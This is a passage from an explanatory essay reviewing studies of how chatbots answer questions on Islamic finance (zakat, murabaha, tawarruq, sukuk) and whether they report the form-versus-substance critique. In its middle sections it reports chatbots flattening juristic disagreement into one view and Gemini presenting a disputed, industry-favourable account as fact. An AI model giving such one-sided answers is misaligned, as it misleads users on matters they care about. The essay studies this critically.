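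The choice of method makes a large difference. Suppose a worker with no earlier savings earns $40,000, spends $20,000 on basic needs and $8,000 on other things, and still has the remaining $12,000 when zakat falls due. Assume each sum is above the nisab.

| What the worker counts | Zakat (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Gross salary | 1,000 |
| Salary after basic needs | 500 |
| Salary after all living expenses (ChatGPT's method) | 300 |
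| Only the savings left at the end of the year | 300 |

ChatGPT's method gives the same result here as the traditional rule, so it is hard to call it fundamentally inaccurate. The weakest part is the deduction of "secondary" expenses, which goes further than a deduction for basic needs. ChatGPT's larger fault was presenting one method as the only one. *Islamic Large Language Models* (Mouhoub, 2026), a survey of the field, holds that an answer must represent legitimate disagreement among jurists and not reduce it to a single view. A good answer would have told an Indonesian worker which method BAZNAS uses and that other scholars permit deductions. The grading had the same fault because it treated one side's rule as the correct one.

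### Partnership contracts and doubts about riba

ChatGPT did worse on profit-and-loss sharing. In *Artificial intelligence precision*, Athief, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5 on mudaraba and musharaka in January 2024. They compared its explanations with the textbooks that Indonesia's sharia supervisors study for their certification. The test included general comprehension, legal basis, types of contract, terms and conditions, and practical use. The answers averaged 2.53 out of 5 for validity, which by the waqf study's scoring guide would mean that less than half of a typical answer agreed with the references. Answers on the contracts' terms and conditions scored below 2.

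Scoring low on conditions is a serious weakness because the conditions decide whether a partnership is lawful. For example, an answer that divided a mudaraba's losses in the same ratio as its profits would sound fair to a beginner but be wrong. Elmahjub and colleagues found that much newer models also did badly when they had to list a contract's exact conditions.

On waqf, by contrast, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.48 for validity in July 2024. Susanti and colleagues gave it full marks on basic concepts and 3.50 on contemporary issues, where it oversimplified and attributed some views to the wrong schools. The waqf and zakat studies both found ChatGPT better at definitions than at modern practice. But Athief co-wrote the studies of waqf, zakat and partnerships, so they are not independent. Their scores are also hard to compare. The waqf researchers first told ChatGPT to act as an expert speaking to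 a layperson, and in one prompt they explicitly asked for the scholarly debate about cash endowments. ChatGPT then listed four arguments on each side.

Another study by the same lead author is closer to the dispute over Islamic banking. In *Artificial intelligence and Islamic law in finance*, Athief, Mawardi and colleagues (2025) put the public's doubts about riba to ChatGPT. They report moderate accuracy, with weaknesses where a question called for context or a deeper knowledge of jurisprudence. A model needs both to explain why a bank may charge 5,000 dollars on a murabaha but not on a loan. A model that can define riba correctly may still give a poor answer to a customer who asks how the two differ.

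### Cases for a sharia adviser

A bank's sharia advisers have to notice what is wrong with a particular deal and decide what to do about it; they seldom need a definition. Jokhio (2024), in a master's project at Pakistan's Institute of Business Administration, wrote ten complex financing scenarios and got a sharia scholar's response to them. He then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI to identify the problem in each scenario, cite a basis in Islamic law and advise the bank, and graded their answers against the scholar's.

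| Task | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Cite a legal basis | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Advise the bank | 50% | 50% | 0% |

To see why advice is harder, suppose a bank discovers that it sold a machine to a customer before buying it. Many introductions to murabaha explain that this is forbidden, but they are less likely to explain what to do once the customer has the machine and has paid three instalments. The bank might have to cancel the contract, sign a new one or give its profit to charity. Jokhio concludes that the models were useful for a first check but limited when the bank had already carried out the transaction.

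With ten scenarios, the drop from 70% to 50% may amount to only two cases. A model that is right half the time on average would still get at least seven of ten right about 17% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. Meta AI's 0% is stronger evidence of a real weakness, since such a model would fail all ten only about 0.1% of the time. Jokhio graded the answers himself, and another scholar might have given different advice on some of the deals.

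The correct advice can also depend on the country. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Augmented Learning* describes a test of ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini and Copilot on Islamic inheritance law, including the reformed laws of Egypt, Pakistan and Iran. The researchers assessed how accurate the answers were and how well the chatbots explained them, and ChatGPT-4 did best. Written answers suit such questions because a model can explain how the classical rule differs from national law.

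### Why similarity to an expert is not accuracy

Some researchers replace the expert graders with software. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* reports a pilot in which one AI agent checked citations and scored the answers, while another compared them side by side. GPT-4o scored 3.93 for Islamic accuracy and 3.38 for citations, and the Arabic model Fanar scored 2.76 and 1.82. Software graders like these are meant to assess whether a statement is true. A simpler approach measures only how closely a chatbot's text resembles an expert's.

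In *Etika Penggunaan ChatGPT dalam Pendidikan dan Ekonomi Islam*, Nilamsari, Ichsan and colleagues (2025) interviewed a professor of Islamic economics and a senior manager at Bank Syariah Indonesia, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. They report that its answers were 85% to 90% similar to the banker's on Islamic banking and more than 90% similar to the professor's on Islamic economic thought. They infer from the second figure that ChatGPT can explain the basic concepts fairly accurately.

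That does not follow. One of their three measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

J = shared words / all words

If a chatbot adds "not" before "a form" in the sentence "Most jurists hold that bank interest is a form of riba", the new sentence contradicts the original. The two still share 11 of 12 different words, which makes them 92% similar by word overlap.

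Word order can matter just as much. "The bank buys the car before it sells the car" describes a lawful murabaha, and "The bank sells the car before it buys the car" describes a forbidden sale. Both sentences use the same words, so their Jaccard similarity is 100%. The other two measures, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, compare texts as lists of numbers, and if those numbers are word counts, the two lists are also identical. More advanced methods are designed to represent meaning, but they still tend to give high scores to any two texts on the same subject.

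Jaccard similarity can also understate how close two statements are in meaning. "Interest is riba" and "Lenders may not charge for the use of money" make nearly the same point but share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is zero.

A percentage like this also needs something to compare it with. ChatGPT's score would be impressive if two Islamic bankers' answers to the same questions were 87% similar, but it would mean nothing if ChatGPT's answer about murabaha were just as similar to the banker's answer about leases. Nilamsari and colleagues report neither comparison.

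The researchers report that ChatGPT emphasised legal maxims, scripture and academic arguments, while the banker emphasised banking practice, fatwas and the rules of Indonesia's financial regulator. A customer would notice that difference, but it hardly affected the similarity score. The score also depends on the choice of expert. If the researchers had compared the same answers with the writings of a critic such as Siddiqi, the similarity might have been lower, though the answers would have been just as accurate.

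## Whether models report the form-versus-substance critique

No published study appears to score language models on whether they mention the form-versus-substance critique. Researchers have graded models on rulings, conditions and calculations, but their answer keys give no marks for telling a customer that many Islamic economists see little difference between an Islamic finance product and a conventional loan. The available evidence comes from a few cases and from how researchers chose their questions.

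Two studies test how models handle disagreements among Muslim jurists, though not the form-versus-substance critique. *IslamicMMLU*, by Abdelaal and colleagues, includes questions on which all four options are correct, one for each Sunni school. The schools' names are hidden, so a model's choices show which school it favours. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini often gave conditional answers on music and on conflicting scholarly opinions, weighing the opposing views instead of permitting or forbidding. Researchers can therefore test how models handle disagreement, and models can report it. But a model could describe all four schools well and still not mention economists' doubts about whether Islamic banks' products differ in substance from interest-bearing loans.

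### A law student's research with ChatGPT

The most direct evidence comes from Intisar Rabb's Islamic Law Lab at Harvard Law School, where students questioned ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024 and checked its answers against their own research. Islamic Law Blog's *Islamic Law and ChatGPT*, which introduces their essays, reports that ChatGPT often had the outline of a subject right but sometimes left out crucial details.

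*Navigating the Prohibition of Ribā in the Modern Islamic World*, a January 2025 essay by Robert Shepard, one of the students, asked how well modern Islamic finance reconciles the ban on riba with the practical needs of lending. ChatGPT recommended El-Gamal's book *Islamic Finance: Law, Economics, and Practice* and summarised its argument that the industry attends too much to form and too little to substance. It also pointed to two letters from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the American bank regulator that approved murabaha because it resembles secured lending. A reader who followed up these suggestions would have found the critics' main claim in both sources, though the regulator treated it as a reason for approval.

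Shepard found ChatGPT's summaries accurate on the surface but too shallow on the tension between murabaha's compliance with the rules and its resemblance to a loan. The account of tawarruq in Saudi Arabia lacked context. ChatGPT also tended to favour "widely accepted narratives" and sometimes left out the criticism that tawarruq circumvents the sharia. That omission matters most, because the critics' case is strongest against organised tawarruq. The criticism was not obscure, since the International Islamic Fiqh Academy had prohibited organised tawarruq 15 years earlier.

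The essay doesn't give its prompts, the model version or a count to support "sometimes". Its research question asks how well a system works, which also invites an answer about where the system fails. The essay is therefore good evidence that a chatbot in 2024 could report the critique to a law student who went looking for it, but poor evidence of what a bank customer would have learned by asking what a murabaha is. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may give fuller answers.

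### What a three-word prompt produced

Published transcripts could show what such a customer gets, but few give the prompt, the model and the date. The closest to giving all three is *islamic banking principles*, a page from Sneos, a service that compares chatbots. The prompt is the page's title, the date is 2 October 2025, and the chatbots are named without their versions. The page includes answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral, but an earlier copy shows an error message in place of ChatGPT's answer. The date of that answer is therefore doubtful, which leaves the answers from Gemini and Mistral.

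Neither Gemini nor Mistral mentioned the critique or tawarruq. The prompt partly explains this, because a user who types "principles" is asking about ideals, not about how well banks live up to them. But Gemini's answer, which was 56 sentences long by the site's count, included an unrequested section on the challenges Islamic banks face. It listed complexity, inconsistent standards, liquidity, competition and public perception. Under public perception, it wrote that "misconceptions about Islamic banking can hinder its adoption". A reader could easily conclude that people who doubt the industry have misunderstood it.

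Gemini also wrote that returns on sukuk depend on the performance of the underlying asset and not on a fixed interest rate. That is the ideal, but Usmani complained in 2007 that most sukuk paid investors a percentage based on an interest rate, and a lease-based sukuk can still set its rent that way. Gemini's answer is worse than one that omits the critique, because it describes the market in a way the critics dispute and presents that description as fact. Two answers to one prompt cannot show how often models do this.

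### A chatbot in place of a survey

*Do Muslims Only Agree on Economics?* (2026), a chapter from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, put 15 questions about politics, economics and society to a GPT-based chatbot, in two stages, to capture the opinions that prevail among Muslims. The answers varied on politics and culture. On economics, the chapter reports "a remarkable trend of unanimity", which covers the harm done by riba and the ability of zakat and religious endowments to relieve poverty. It attributes this agreement to the progress of Islamic finance.

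Muslims disagree on some of this. Al-Azhar's institute approved fixed returns on bank deposits in late 2002, and the Fiqh Academy rejected them in January 2003. El-Gamal thinks much of conventional finance is compatible with Islamic law, while Siddiqi thinks much of Islamic finance isn't compatible with it. The unanimity must therefore come partly from the questions or from the chatbot.

The questions may have been too general to reveal the dispute. Usmani, Siddiqi, El-Gamal and Tantawi would all have agreed that riba is wrong, but they differ over which transactions count as riba. Likewise, people who agree that zakat helps the poor can disagree about whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor. A survey of people with the same wording might also have found near-unanimity and missed the dispute.

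The chatbot could also have removed minority views. Suppose that 80% of Muslims hold the majority view on each of five economic questions. A chatbot that always gives the most common view will produce five majority answers, and the other 20% will disappear. Even a chatbot that chose each answer at random, in proportion to the number of people who hold it, would produce five majority answers about a third of the time:

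0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a handful of agreeing answers from one chatbot is very weak evidence that people agree.

In the chapter's favour, the same chatbot gave varied answers on politics and culture, so it does not hide every disagreement. Muslims may agree more when they write about economics than when they write about politics. But supporters of Islamic economics may also write most of the material on it, and the chatbot's answers would look the same in either case. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking a sample of people the 15 questions and comparing the spread of answers. Without that comparison, the chapter is stronger evidence about the chatbot's answers than about Muslims' views.

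*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general explanation of how this could happen. Developers optimise most such systems to give a single fluent answer, which tends to turn legitimate disagreement among jurists into an apparent consensus. The paper adds that a chatbot can easily confuse uncertainty that comes from having seen little text on a subject with uncertainty that comes from disagreement among jurists. A user who reads "opinions vary" cannot tell which kind it reflects. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it.

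### What the larger tests take for granted

*Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, the experiment that varied what users reveal about themselves, left out many of the questions to which the critique most applies. It began with 430 questions that seemed to have different Islamic and conventional answers. It dropped 48 because the conventional answer was not accurate enough, and another 78 (18% of the 430) because the two answers described the same economic outcome in different words.

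Those 78 questions are a small piece of evidence for the critics. Experts working on something else found that nearly one in five of the supposed differences between Islamic and conventional finance made no economic difference. The figure is weak evidence of how often banks disguise interest, because the questions come from a book of standards and also cover matters such as guarantees and agency. The questions would have been ideal for testing whether a model notices that two contracts have different names and the same result, but the twelve models were not tested on them.

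The experts followed a written guideline for separating real differences from verbal ones. It uses a murabaha and a conventional instalment loan as its example of a difference that is "economic, not merely terminological". It describes the murabaha as a cost-plus sale with no interest and the loan as interest-bearing, with an annual percentage rate.

Critics dispute that example. When a bank resells a 100,000-dollar machine for 105,000 payable in a year, the buyer pays 5 percent a year, even if the contract never mentions a rate. Whether the extra 5,000 is interest or profit depends on what the law calls it. The guideline therefore supports its claim of an economic difference with a difference in terminology.

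The researchers could have given better reasons for treating a murabaha and a loan as different. A late murabaha debt does not grow, and the bank bears the loss if the machine burns before the resale. Under another part of the guideline, the experts must exclude a pair of answers if the legal form differs but the cash flows, risks and obligations are identical. A murabaha and a loan differ in some of these respects, so the researchers were right by that rule to treat them as different. El-Gamal could accept this classification and still make the critics' objection that the differences are too small to matter, because the rule does not consider their size.

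The guideline's example of two products with the same outcome is a shrinking partnership and a shared-equity mortgage with the same payments and division of risk. Many critics want banks to use partnerships more, and they often attack murabaha. Yet in the guideline's examples, the partnership counts as equivalent to its conventional counterpart and the murabaha does not. This classification is consistent, because the guideline stipulates identical terms for the partnership, but it shows that the researchers' purpose was very different from the critics'.

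The format would have kept models from reporting the critique in any case. A model had to pick one of four answers, each applying one set of rules, so it could not reply that the payments would be much the same either way and that scholars disagree about whether this matters. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* acknowledges that judging answers that present both frameworks, with their sources, would require a different test.

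### Full marks without the critique

A program that can search AAOIFI's standards, but no other text on Islamic finance, could in principle get full marks on SAHM's 811 questions about the standards, because the team drew the questions and answers from that text. It could find the rules that a bank must own a car before reselling it and that a late-payment penalty goes to charity. It would have no access to El-Gamal's argument that the sale imitates a loan, but no answer depends on that argument. An economist who can explain the critique perfectly could still fail the test for not knowing the conditions of a valid lease.

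A model can describe the rules for sukuk accurately and still miss the form-versus-substance critique. The list of topics in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* describes sukuk as asset-backed certificates in which the investor holds a share of ownership, which is a fair summary of what AAOIFI requires. But very few of the sukuk that Dusuki and Mokhtar examined were asset-backed, so a model that repeated this description to an investor would misdescribe most of that sample.

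AAOIFI is also a party to the dispute. Siddiqi criticised its standards, and it accepted only some of Usmani's objections to sukuk. A model that has learned the standards may therefore be able to state AAOIFI's decisions but not the past and continuing objections to them.

A model earns no points on SAHM's written questions for accurately describing the form-versus-substance critique, and doing so might lose it the point for directness. *Can LLMs Compute Zakat?* likewise checks whether the calculated amount is right and does not cover zakat's effect on inequality.

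The test makers had good reasons for these choices. Graders need an answer they can check, and AAOIFI's text supplies one that many banks follow. The question of whether a murabaha is too much like a loan has no single correct multiple-choice answer. A customer who has already decided to use an Islamic bank also needs the rule more than the debate. Elbadry and colleagues state that they intended SAHM only to test whether answers are faithful to their sources, not to adjudicate between schools of thought. The later experiment had a further reason to drop the 78 questions. Both frameworks lead to the same advice on them, so they could not be used to measure whether a cue leads a model to give a person materially different advice. Still, a high score on these tests does not prove that a model gives a balanced explanation of Islamic finance.

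### Why a model might leave the critique out

One explanation is that models learn about Islamic finance mostly from banks, textbooks and regulators, which describe the products but seldom criticize them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Shepard's remark about "widely accepted narratives" fits this explanation, as does a result from *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*. Without any cue, models gave Islamic answers to about 40% of the English questions on sukuk and 5% of those on letters of credit. The researchers conclude that models have learned Islamic finance as a vocabulary of products and not as a body of rules, which one would expect if they learned mostly from product descriptions. But there were only 13 questions on sukuk and 7 on letters of credit, and critics write about sukuk too.

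The training text must include the critique, because ChatGPT summarised El-Gamal's version of it. If the training text explains why models omit the critique, the reason must be how rarely it appears there. A short answer has room for only the most common points, and the critique may not be among them. For a model with public training data, researchers could count how many pages that explain murabaha also mention its resemblance to a loan. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

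There is somewhat better evidence that the user's wording matters. A bare request for "principles" produced no critique, while a law student who asked how well the system works was told about El-Gamal. In the study of religious endowments by Susanti and colleagues, a prompt that asked for the scholarly debate produced four arguments on each side. These cases also differ in model, date and subject, so they do not isolate the effect of wording. A proper comparison would ask one model several versions of the question, from "What is murabaha?" to "Is murabaha really different from a loan?", many times each. Wording is also not the whole explanation, because Gemini went well beyond a definition, adding an unrequested section on challenges, and still left out the best-known objection.

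A third possibility is that models defer on religious matters and avoid anything that sounds like criticism of a faith. There is little evidence for this and some against it. The models in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* readily discussed disagreement about music. In the tests by Atif and colleagues, Gemini declined most questions only after it was warned to decline if in any doubt. A deferential model would probably also hedge and refer the user to a scholar, but Gemini's account of Islamic banking was confident throughout.

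Models might still show a narrower form of deference, in which they discuss a dispute between jurists but tend not to write that a religious community's banks charge interest under another name. Researchers could test this by asking the same model about investment funds that call themselves ethical. If its answers mention, unprompted, that critics doubt those funds' claims but never mention doubts about Islamic banks, the religious subject is probably the reason.

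Developers could also cause the omission by training a model on answers that state only the ruling, since the model may learn that a good answer contains nothing else. There is no evidence for or against this explanation. Elbadry and colleagues trained three Arabic models on SAHM's examples, but they measured the effect on scores, not on whether the models still mentioned disagreement.

### Whether to raise the critique unasked

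The best argument for raising the critique is that people can't ask about a dispute they don't know exists. Someone who has never heard of tawarruq will not ask whether the Fiqh Academy prohibits it. Users may also repeat what they read without checking it. Abdul Samad (2025), in *AI In Islamic Finance Is A Tool That Must Be Used Responsibly*, describes a student who announced that ChatGPT allowed a certain guarantee contract for "buy now, pay later" purchases, but who had no other source when asked. One anecdote cannot show how common this is, but the student was taking a class on the subject, and most customers know less about it.

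Knowing about the dispute matters especially to people who choose an Islamic product for religious reasons, and often pay more for it. If they later learn that a leading body of jurists regards the product as riba, they may feel that the bank or the chatbot misled them about what mattered most to them. A customer who knows of the dispute can ask a scholar before signing, or choose a lease over a tawarruq.

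Islamic scholarship supports openness about disagreement. Elmahjub and colleagues cite al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist, for the view that a qualified jurist must know the legitimate differences of opinion. Athief and colleagues quote a traditional saying that the diversity of the community is a mercy. *Ansari*'s developers aimed for the chatbot to report consensus where it exists and otherwise present the positions fairly, without deciding between them.

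One objection to raising the critique unprompted is that it may be irrelevant. A customer who wants to know the monthly payment on a car does not need an explanation of Sharia arbitrage, and people will learn to skip the explanation if a model adds it to every answer. Fairness is a harder problem. A chatbot that explains an ordinary mortgage does not usually add that most Muslim jurists consider it forbidden. If it volunteers criticism of the Islamic product but not of the conventional one, it treats only the Islamic product as suspect.

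A model that reports the critique badly can also mislead readers. "Critics say Islamic finance is just interest in disguise" is short and true, but a devout reader may conclude that an ordinary loan would be no worse. Usmani and Siddiqi would be appalled by that conclusion, because they make the criticism to keep people away from interest. The weaker models in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* chose a wrong rule in more than half of their Islamic answers, and there is no reason to expect them to handle the objections to those rules more reliably.

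Some believers would add that a machine should not cast doubt on a product that a sharia board has approved. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, the Fiqh Academy holds that qualified scholars must vet what AI produces on religious matters. That principle applies as much to a chatbot that calls a product lawful as to one that reports objections, though a chatbot that names the scholars who disagree makes no ruling of its own.

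A workable test for whether to mention the critique is therefore whether the answer asserts something that the critics deny. An answer telling a customer that Islamic banks share risk instead of charging interest does this, so it should also include the critics' view. The case is weaker for an answer that only explains how to calculate an instalment, because it takes no position on the dispute.

| The user asks | What a good answer includes |
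|---|---|
| What would I pay each month on this murabaha? | The sum, and what happens if a payment is late |
| What is murabaha? | The steps of the contract and one sentence on the dispute |
| How does an Islamic bank differ from an ordinary one? | The critique and the defence, because the difference is what they dispute |
| Can I raise cash through tawarruq? | The 2009 prohibition of the organised form, and the fact that some sharia boards approve it |
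| How much zakat do I owe? | The sum and the method, with any choice between schools that changes it |
| Does zakat reduce inequality? | The aim, and the small or mixed effects that studies have found |

Chatbots can mention the dispute briefly. Nilamsari and colleagues suggest that they label the authority behind a statement, for example as the opinion of most scholars, so that readers can see that others disagree. For the second question in the table, one more sentence would be enough: "Most jurists accept murabaha as a sale, but some Islamic economists object that it often works much like a loan."
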